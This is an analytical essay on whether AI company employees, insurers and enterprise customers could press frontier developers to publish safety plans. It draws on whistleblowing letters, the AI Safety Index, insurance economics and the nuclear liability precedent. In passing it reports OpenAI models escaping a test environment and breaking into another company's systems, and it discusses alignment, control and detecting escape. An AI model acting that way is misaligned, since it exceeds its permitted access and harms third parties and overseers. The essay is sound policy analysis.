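# Employees, insurers and enterprise customers as pressure on AI developers to publish safety plans

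## What a safety plan is and how outside pressure could bring one out

A safety plan is a company's public account of how it will keep its advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, up to and including superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every kind of intellectual work. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, would owe the public such a plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. All three leaders publish a good deal about safety, but critics say none has published a complete, credible plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly graded review of the industry, supports that criticism. Its reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three strongest companies.

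An AI developer needs, or may come to need, what its employees, potential insurers and business customers can provide. These groups can't order it to publish a safety plan, as a government can, but each might be able to use that need to pressure it into publishing one.

### Four kinds of document

Whether a developer looks open about safety depends a great deal on which document one considers. OpenAI, for example, has published system cards, a frontier safety framework and a policy on how staff raise concerns, but it still has no safety plan in the full sense.

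OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, last updated in January 2026, sets out which violations employees can report, which channels they can use, how the company investigates, and what protection they have from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute scored such policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, most of them taken from international whistleblowing standards. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework. It got zero for anonymous two-way contact with investigators, for a right of appeal, and for watching for retaliation after a case closes. It got 2 for protecting people who report that the company has deceived regulators, outside evaluators or the public. Such a policy matters to anyone who wants to warn the world about a danger, but it doesn't cover how the company will deal with that danger.

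A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published when the model is released. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes tests by the company and by outsiders in three categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that one version of the model had reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which required adequate safeguards before release. Outside testers then attacked those safeguards to look for weaknesses. The card covers one finished model, so readers cannot tell from it what OpenAI would do with a system too capable for its tests to measure.

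A frontier safety framework is a published policy that sets out in advance which capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. If a model reaches the top level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to notify any outside body when a model crosses the threshold, and OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The larger gap is that the framework does not yet specify safeguards for the Critical level, which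 is where a safety plan would have to work.

The Future of Life Institute gives the most detailed public account of what a full safety plan would contain. The developer would have a technical agenda highly likely to solve both alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and control (keeping it contained if alignment fails). It would be able to show that it could detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping. The plan would state when the developer would halt development and how it would build up its defences against hostile states before the most dangerous systems exist. It would also explain who would govern a superintelligence, including how to prevent insiders from using it to seize political power, and what would happen to people whose work it replaces.

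That list is very demanding. No one yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so it is fair to object that nobody could honestly write the technical agenda. The objection is much weaker for the rest of the list, because a company can state its conditions for stopping, or the limits on its own executives, without having solved alignment.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind's safety team published in April 2025, is probably the closest thing to a plan that exists. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system roughly as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults.) The team names four sources of severe harm: misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from many actors together, but it addresses only the first two. It proposes to defend against misalignment both through the model's training and through the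 security around it. The company would release a system only if it had a structured argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the safeguards would catch it misbehaving. The work is serious, but it is a research agenda from a safety team, and the level of AI it defines falls well short of superintelligence.

### OpenAI's "safety strategy"

OpenAI may have something closer to a safety plan than anything it has published. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mention that Tomek Korbak had "co-authored OpenAI's safety strategy". They do not say what the strategy covers or whether outsiders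 can read it.

No public document is known to be called a "safety plan", though several could be what employees, insurers and enterprise customers had in mind. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company calls a "current snapshot", states five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. OpenAI has also publicly described a safety strategy of five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and system safety. A reader would need to know what the company does under each of these headings and when it would judge a layer to have failed.

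OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), set out what they call "our plan" in *Built for broad benefit*, an essay published on 8 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index five days earlier, but it cites the essay in the introduction as one of several recent endorsements of an option to slow or pause frontier development. All of these endorsements depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and none defines what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it was over.

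The strategy Korbak worked on may or may not be public. If it is an internal document, asking OpenAI for a safety plan is partly asking it to release something that already exists, which is a much smaller request than asking it to write a plan from scratch.

### Who publishes what in 2026

The index is the best single record of what is public. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades.

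| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Frontier safety framework | Policy on raising concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Published | Published |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Published | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Published | Not published; details in survey |
| Meta | D+ | F | Published | Not published; details in survey |
| Z.ai | D- | F | None | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | None | None found |
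| xAI | F | F | Published | Not published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None | None found |
| Mistral | F | F | None | Says it has one; not published |

Of nine companies, five have published a frontier safety framework, two have published a policy on raising concerns, and none has published a safety plan. The industry's weakest domain is "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's approach to mitigation "sensible but entirely inadequate". The Institute also looked for companies that had given a numerical estimate of the chance that their alignment or control measures would fail, and found none.

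Whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is a separate question from how good the policy is. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it averaged 5.6 out of 10 based on its survey answers and code of conduct, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4 and below Anthropic's 5.7, the highest score. All three companies scored zero on every measure of whether a company checks that its reporting system works.

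These grades deserve some caution because the Institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves and admits that it struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. One of its indicators is also whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a developer that rejects that position loses credit. The argument here relies mostly on the counts of published documents, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of superintelligence.

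Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the same index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a replacement.

### Why a developer might prefer silence

Developers have some defensible reasons for not publishing a plan. A plaintiff's lawyer can use a written plan as evidence by comparing it with what the company actually did. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors, in a consumer-protection case modelled on an earlier one against Meta. This deterrent could weaken if the law changed. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless.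 A document about precautions would then be less risky for a developer, because carelessness would no longer be the issue. Competition also matters. Anthropic has argued that it could be counterproductive for one company to take strong precautions regardless of what its competitors do, and a company that thinks so will hesitate to publish a promise that binds it alone. Published promises can also be quoted after a company weakens them. The Institute quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, next to the weaker wording that replaced it. And some developers may not know what to write. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one, and pointed to the "many uncertainties" in a quickly changing field.

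### Three levers

Employees have information that outsiders lack. Anthropic, for instance, commits to showing all its full-time staff the unredacted version of a safety roadmap that the public may see only in part. Staff can object internally, sign petitions, speak to the press or leave, and a developer that competes for a small number of researchers has reason to care. But staff can also lose their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

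Insurers could put pressure on developers through underwriting, the process of assessing a company's risk, setting conditions and fixing a price before covering it. An insurer could make a credible safety plan one of those conditions. It could also refuse to cover the worst losses. This pressure works only if the developer wants the insurance.

Enterprise customers, businesses that buy AI services, already check their suppliers before signing and during the contract, and they could add a safety plan to the documents they request. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index for roughly this use, as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves rather than a ranking of products. Requesting a plan puts very little pressure on a developer if the customer signs without receiving one.

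### How to tell whether a lever worked

Companies seldom say that they published a safety plan because of pressure, and several kinds of pressure tend to occur at the same time. Five questions, called the attribution tests, help to tell them apart.

1. Did the action follow the demand? If the company had already decided, the demand did not cause the decision.
2. Does it match what was asked? A better hotline for staff is no answer to a request for a safety plan.
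3. What reason did the company give? This is weak evidence, since most companies would sooner credit their own values than their critics.
4. What else could explain it? A law, an incident, press coverage or a rival's move may account for the timing just as well.
5. Did it last? A pledge that the company drops a year later changed what it said and perhaps nothing that it did.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Korbak and his colleagues want OpenAI to keep its September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If OpenAI brings in auditors that month, it will be hard to tell which pressure led it to do so. The index adds to the difficulty, because the Future of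 Life Institute intends it to create reputational pressure too.

The tests lead to four possible verdicts. A lever *moved the company* if the company acted after the demand, the action matched the demand and lasted, and no other explanation fits as well. It *contributed* if the action fits the demand at least in part but something else was pushing the company the same way. It had *no visible effect* if someone used it and the company had time to respond but took no visible action that fits the demand, though a private concession would go unnoticed. It is *untested* if nobody who holds it has yet made the demand, which is not evidence that asking would fail.

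OpenAI's policy on raising concerns shows how the tests work. In June 2024 a group of AI company staff demanded a "right to warn", the freedom to voice concerns about risk without retaliation. A public copy of the policy dates from October 2024, after the demand. The policy only partly meets that demand, because a reporting channel inside the company gives staff less than the freedom to speak outside it. It was still in place in 2026, when OpenAI revised it. But the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (*AI安全指数* in Chinese) adds that OpenAI published the policy only after media reports had exposed its highly restrictive non-disparagement agreements, which bar employees or former employees from criticising the company. Because the press was pushing in the same direction, this evidence shows at most that the staff campaign contributed.

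## The case for employees

The "right to warn" campaign, which preceded OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, is the best source for the argument that employees can put pressure on AI developers. Its supporters think contracts, money and gaps in the law keep staff quiet about the dangers they see.

### The right to warn

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

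The signatories argued that the companies knew, but did not publish, what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with the public. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, which the signatories did not trust special corporate structures to overcome. Until governments could supervise the companies properly, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Lawrence Lessig, the group's unpaid lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense", in remarks that TIME quoted.

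Confidentiality agreements got in the way by allowing staff to raise a concern only with the company, which might be the one failing to deal with it. Quartz reported that OpenAI staff who refused to sign such agreements lost their equity, or shares in the company. For some people those shares could be worth far more than their salaries, according to TechRepublic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that he was "embarrassed" by the threat to equity people had already earned, and that the company would change the agreement.

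Whistleblower law was not much help either. It mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no lawbreaking. An engineer who thought her company was about to release a model with badly tested safeguards might have had no illegal act to report.

The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk, and would not punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned.
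2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last demand goes furthest, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should first try a good anonymous channel once one exists, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Where no such channel exists, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

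None of the four demands would make a company publish anything, even though the signatories said companies were hiding how well their safeguards work, which a safety plan would have to cover. A company that met all four demands would, however, have to let its staff say publicly that its plan was bad or missing.

### Why a developer might listen

*Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments, sets out the economic case. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more, and a company can't quickly train replacements because the relevant doctorate takes years. Losing staff could therefore kill an AI company, whereas it would not kill Airbnb. The author also thinks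 that staff may spot flaws before their leaders do, and that they know which fixes would help and which would backfire.

The same author acknowledges limits to employees' influence. Executives control the budgets, and a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An employee probably can't stop a release alone, and when people resign in protest, others with similar ideas often replace them. Staff would have to organize, for instance by pressing for an elected representative on the board.

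A job candidate may have a better moment to ask for a safety plan than an employee does. *Potential employees have a unique lever*, written by an anonymous member of staff at an AI company, advises candidates to make safety requests after they receive an offer and before they accept it, when the company has already decided that it wants them. One request it suggests is for "a public and credible safety and alignment plan". It also advises candidates who turn the offer down to tell the recruiter why, because the recruiter has to explain the failure to a manager, and a recurring complaint may reach the people who set strategy. The staff member reports having seen candidates win concessions but names neither the companies nor the concessions, so this is thin evidence that the method works. The method also depends on many candidates asking for the same thing.

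Employees can also influence reporters and legislators, who usually can't check technical claims about an unreleased model. A warning from someone who builds such models is harder for them to dismiss than one from an activist. AI company staff issued a joint statement in July 2026, and within days Rep. Lieu's office used it in *AI models are escaping their cages* to argue for mandatory standards.

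### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

The best evidence that employees can influence a board comes from November 2023. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter. Staff demanded that every director resign, that the board first appoint two new independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Otherwise they might leave "imminently" for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, so they would have lost much less by leaving than in an ordinary resignation. The directors held out at first. Altman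 was back within five days of the firing, and most of the old board left.

Investors were also exploring legal action against the directors, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, stood by Altman. Under the attribution tests, the letter therefore counts as one contribution among several. It was probably the largest, because the staff could leave the directors with almost no company to run, which was a greater threat than a lawsuit.

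The letter had nothing to do with safety disclosure. The closest it came was a complaint that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations against Altman. Staff also had money at stake, because investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. They were defending both their chief executive and their own wealth. A campaign for a safety plan would set them against the chief executive and might lower the value of their shares, so it is far from obvious that 97 per cent of them would join.

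### The 2026 statement on pacing AI

A larger letter, with signatories from several rival companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count soon rose to 1,171, the figure used here, and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later.

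*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from AI companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, AI could improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and society may need a way to slow its development. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means to slow down together don't exist yet. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

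The employees do not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

Many of the signatories are in management. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

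Support among ordinary employees was thinner than readers might assume from the headline number. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and Trask counted on the first day, but these shares are far below the 97 per cent who signed for Altman.

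Critics attacked the statement from opposite directions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, was glad it existed but called it "softpedaling". He wanted the signatories to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. The AI Daily Brief collected complaints that the companies wanted rules that would entrench them, that staff were showing off their virtue, that they were naive about China, and that an industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a competing essay the same day. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he saw wide access to superintelligence as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

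A company can publish a safety plan without an international agreement and without giving up its lead, though publishing has drawbacks. To the charge that companies could simply stop, the signatories reasonably answer that a company that slows down alone loses ground to a less careful one, but this doesn't excuse withholding a safety plan.

The statement contains no request for a safety plan from any company. A few signatories came closer in their own comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more openness about training, the systems companies use internally, risks, and safeguards. The statement would have been much more useful to anyone who wants a safety plan if its main text had included Wolfe's request and addressed it to the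 companies.

The three letters differ in whom they address and in what the signatories threatened to do.

| | OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 747 of 770 OpenAI staff | 13 current and former staff | 1,171 staff of several companies |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | AI companies | US government |
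| Main request | Directors resign, Altman returns | Freedom to voice concerns about risk | Tools to slow AI if necessary |
| Threat | Leave for Microsoft | None | None |
| Safety plan requested | No | No | No |

### Objections

The 2024 letter disappointed some readers who expected to learn what was wrong inside OpenAI. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found it "baffling" that people worried about the fate of humanity had written about their contracts, and in *The Open Letter* he told them to speak up and accept the consequences. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article: some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

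The contracts are a fair explanation for the missing details. Employees who disclosed more would have risked their savings, which a tenured professor urging disclosure would not. But Platformer also complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. The contracts don't explain that omission, because no confidentiality agreement prevents someone from describing what a good safety plan should include and asking for it.

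Equity is a harder problem. The Brookings author expects staff to care less than their leaders about the share price, but the events of November 2023 suggest that they care a good deal. They have more at stake now. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon to be billionaires or worth tens of millions. Employees who embarrass the company while they still hold shares put their own savings at risk. Wealth could also make people braver, since those who have sold shares can afford to resign, but only if the company can't take the money back, which is why the first demand of the 2024 letter matters so much.

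Executives also signed the 2026 statement, and staff put no pressure on their employer by asking for what it already supports. A reader of thezvi's post observed that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as the 2023 letter did, whereas the 2026 statement was aimed at changing US policy. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the statement's text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement came out.

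Defenders can reply that the statement had a different purpose. Schulman valued it for establishing "common knowledge", since signatories at rival companies now know that the others share their worry. Another of thezvi's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public signals like this give policymakers cover to act. Those are real benefits, but they make the statement a form of joint lobbying by staff and management. It is very little evidence of whether staff could make a reluctant company publish a safety plan.

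Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, goes further and doubts that letters from staff achieve much without public support. She told TechRepublic that pressuring boards or withholding investment might do more. The 2023 letter, the only one of the three that came with a threat, is a partial exception.

That threat may not stay credible. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "we could leave" worries a company's leaders only while they can't fill the gap by other means, and that AI is starting to fill it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. The Brookings author predicted instead that staff would gain power as the technology became more powerful. The LessWrong argument is stronger, because a more powerful technology makes its builders more important only as long as it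 still depends on them.

One commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers never had leverage, and that companies fund their work mainly to please the star researchers who make the models more capable. Another called this "really, really false". If the first commenter is even partly right, a demand for a safety plan needs signatures from people who build the models as well as people who study their dangers. Several of the most senior builders have now signed a public statement about risk, but it contained no demands on their employers.

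## The case for insurers

Insurers routinely make demands of the companies they cover in their contracts. Cyber insurers, for instance, often refuse to cover a company until it requires staff to give a second proof of identity when they log in. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a frontier developer until the developer publishes a safety plan. The argument that this would work comes from legal scholars, economists and the history of other dangerous industries.

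### From questionnaire to claim

Underwriting starts with a questionnaire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to ask what safeguards an AI system has and how well the organization behind it understands and governs AI. The paper covers AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight. Its authors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not speak for their employers. An insurer could ask for a safety plan at this stage. A developer without one would have to admit it, but the admission would have no consequences unless it affected the later steps of underwriting.

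The insurer then checks the answers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to run or require performance tests and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An inspector with enough access could also find out whether a developer has built the monitoring described in its plan.

The insurer then sets conditions. If it required the developer to publish a safety plan, either immediately or within six months, it would have to define what makes a plan adequate. Otherwise the developer could meet the condition with a page of principles.

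Insurers then set a price, normally based on past claims. Hardly any exist for frontier AI, so Trout and colleagues suggest using scores from performance tests instead and adjusting the price for each safeguard. A safety plan could earn a discount if the insurer believed it made a claim less likely or smaller.

While the policy runs, the insurer runs further tests on the developer and advises it on reducing losses. At each renewal, the insurer can ask again whether the developer has kept to its plan, and charge more if the developer has weakened it. Staff who sign a petition have no similar regular opportunity to check what happened to their request.

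When a company makes a claim, the insurer investigates before paying and can refuse to pay if the company broke the terms of its policy. A developer that ignored its safety plan could therefore lose its cover. That would make the plan a serious commitment, but it would also give the developer a reason to keep the plan vague.

The insurer could do almost all of this with a confidential plan, because a non-disclosure agreement would still let it see what it needs to understand the risk. It may even prefer secrecy, because it pays when its customer loses a lawsuit, and a published plan can help the other side's lawyers. The best argument for publication is that staff and outside researchers can catch false statements that an insurer would miss. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that many of the report's transparency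 proposals would make both liability and private contracts work better. So insurers would probably benefit from published plans, but they wouldn't necessarily insist on them.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers have good reasons to counteract it and sometimes do so better than a government would. Anyone who regulates safety needs information to set standards, license activities, check results and decide on compensation, and insurers collect much of it anyway. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that government regulators are not paid for performance.

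Insurers have promoted safety in other fields, which gives the case some support. Benjamin Franklin founded a customer-owned fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* offers as a model for AI. The car example is the most relevant to disclosure, but the insurers pay for those ratings themselves, so AI insurers might likewise rate developers without making them publish anything.

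*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the fullest account of when insurance makes an industry safer. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures and certifies AI agents. In his model, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. He expects the largest benefit where companies' existing incentives are worst, above all for catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company. Frontier AI fits that description because developers are racing for market share, rivals can copy the results of safety research, one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders tend to be overconfident.

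Insurers may not realize that benefit. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, settling for box-ticking and even helping customers hide information. An insurer that demands a published plan could lose the customer to a less demanding competitor. He finds that mutuals, specialists and monopolies do better, because they know the industry and keep more of the benefit when losses fall. Trout, who works in insurance, concedes that the market is unlikely to produce such an insurer for frontier AI without government intervention.

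Liability law also affects what an insurer wants. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge that by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer then has reason to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard, but little reason to raise the standard. No frontier developer has published a full safety plan, so a developer without one looks no worse than its competitors. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful, so an insurer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

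### AIUC-1

AIUC is trying to put some of this theory into practice by combining a standard, an audit and insurance. The standard, AIUC-1, sets out what a company should do, an outside auditor checks that the company has done it, and the insurer could lose money if the audit was careless. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025).

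AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover dangers such as unauthorized actions by an agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares it to SOC 2, a security audit that many business customers expect of software suppliers, and notes that its influence will depend partly on how the market receives it. A certificate for an agent resembles a system card more than a safety plan, because it concerns a product that already exists.

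AIUC's staff have also written much of the case for insuring AI. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, who wrote with Trout about the Philadelphia mutual, are two of its founders. Trout says the company did not pay for his 2025 article, and he was an independent researcher when he published two earlier papers on the subject. Their arguments still deserve caution because they recommend a product they sell.

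### What a plan might save: an illustrative example

No one knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the probabilities here are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a developer buys cover with a policy limit of $300 million, the most the insurer will pay. Suppose also that the chance of a loss large enough to use up the whole limit is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 each year. The expected claim is the limit multiplied by that chance:

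- $300 million × 1/10,000 = $30,000 a year
- $300 million × 1/100 = $3 million a year

If a safety plan halved the risk, the insurer would save between $15,000 and $1.5 million a year in expected claims, which is the most it could take off the premium without cutting its own margin. According to Trout, OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, or about $1.5 million an hour. Even at the top of the range, the discount would be worth about one hour's revenue, which is very little compared with the legal and competitive risks of publishing the plan.

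Actual premiums would be much higher than expected claims. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least six times the largest expected claim in the example. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so a plan that made the risk easier to judge could save the developer more than the drop in expected claims. But even a plan that halved the premium would save at most $15 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's projected revenue.

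A higher limit raises the stakes in proportion.

| Policy limit | Expected claim per year | Saving if the plan halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30,000 to $3 million | $15,000 to $1.5 million |
| $2 billion | $200,000 to $20 million | $100,000 to $10 million |
| $20 billion | $2 million to $200 million | $1 million to $100 million |

Trout suggests a legal minimum of about $2 billion for frontier developers, and thinks commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. Even at $20 billion, the saving is less than 1 per cent of the same revenue. He also expects insurers would stop offering cover much above $500 million unless the government stepped in.

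Compulsory insurance would change the result far more than a higher limit would. If the law barred developers from releasing models without insurance, and every insurer required a published plan, a developer without a plan would lose sales as well as a discount. Losing a week's revenue would cost about $250 million on OpenAI's projection, more than 160 times the largest saving under the $300 million policy. This depends on insurers requiring publication and on the law barring captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise, the largest developers could insure themselves.

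The developer owes whatever exceeds the limit. If a disaster did $20 billion of damage for which it was liable, a $300 million policy would pay 1.5 per cent. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could afford the rest, that smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors kept funding them. When a company can't pay, its victims bear the loss unless the government compensates them. The limit also weakens the insurer's interest in safety. If the plan made such a disaster half as likely, the insurer would receive only 1.5 per cent of the benefit, so even an accurate discount would greatly understate the plan's value to everyone else.

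### The nuclear precedent

Insurers have dealt with a technology like this before, one with rare accidents and potentially enormous damage. American utilities mostly refused to build commercial nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and capped the industry's liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the payments work today:

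1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that total the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay.

In exchange, reactor owners accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of coverage. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

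One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the first-layer policies. Its engineers follow a plant through design, construction and operation, and inspect it on site to assess the risk, help set the premium and recommend improvements (American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*). A poor engineering rating adds a surcharge. Trout reports that these ratings agree reasonably well with the federal regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth.

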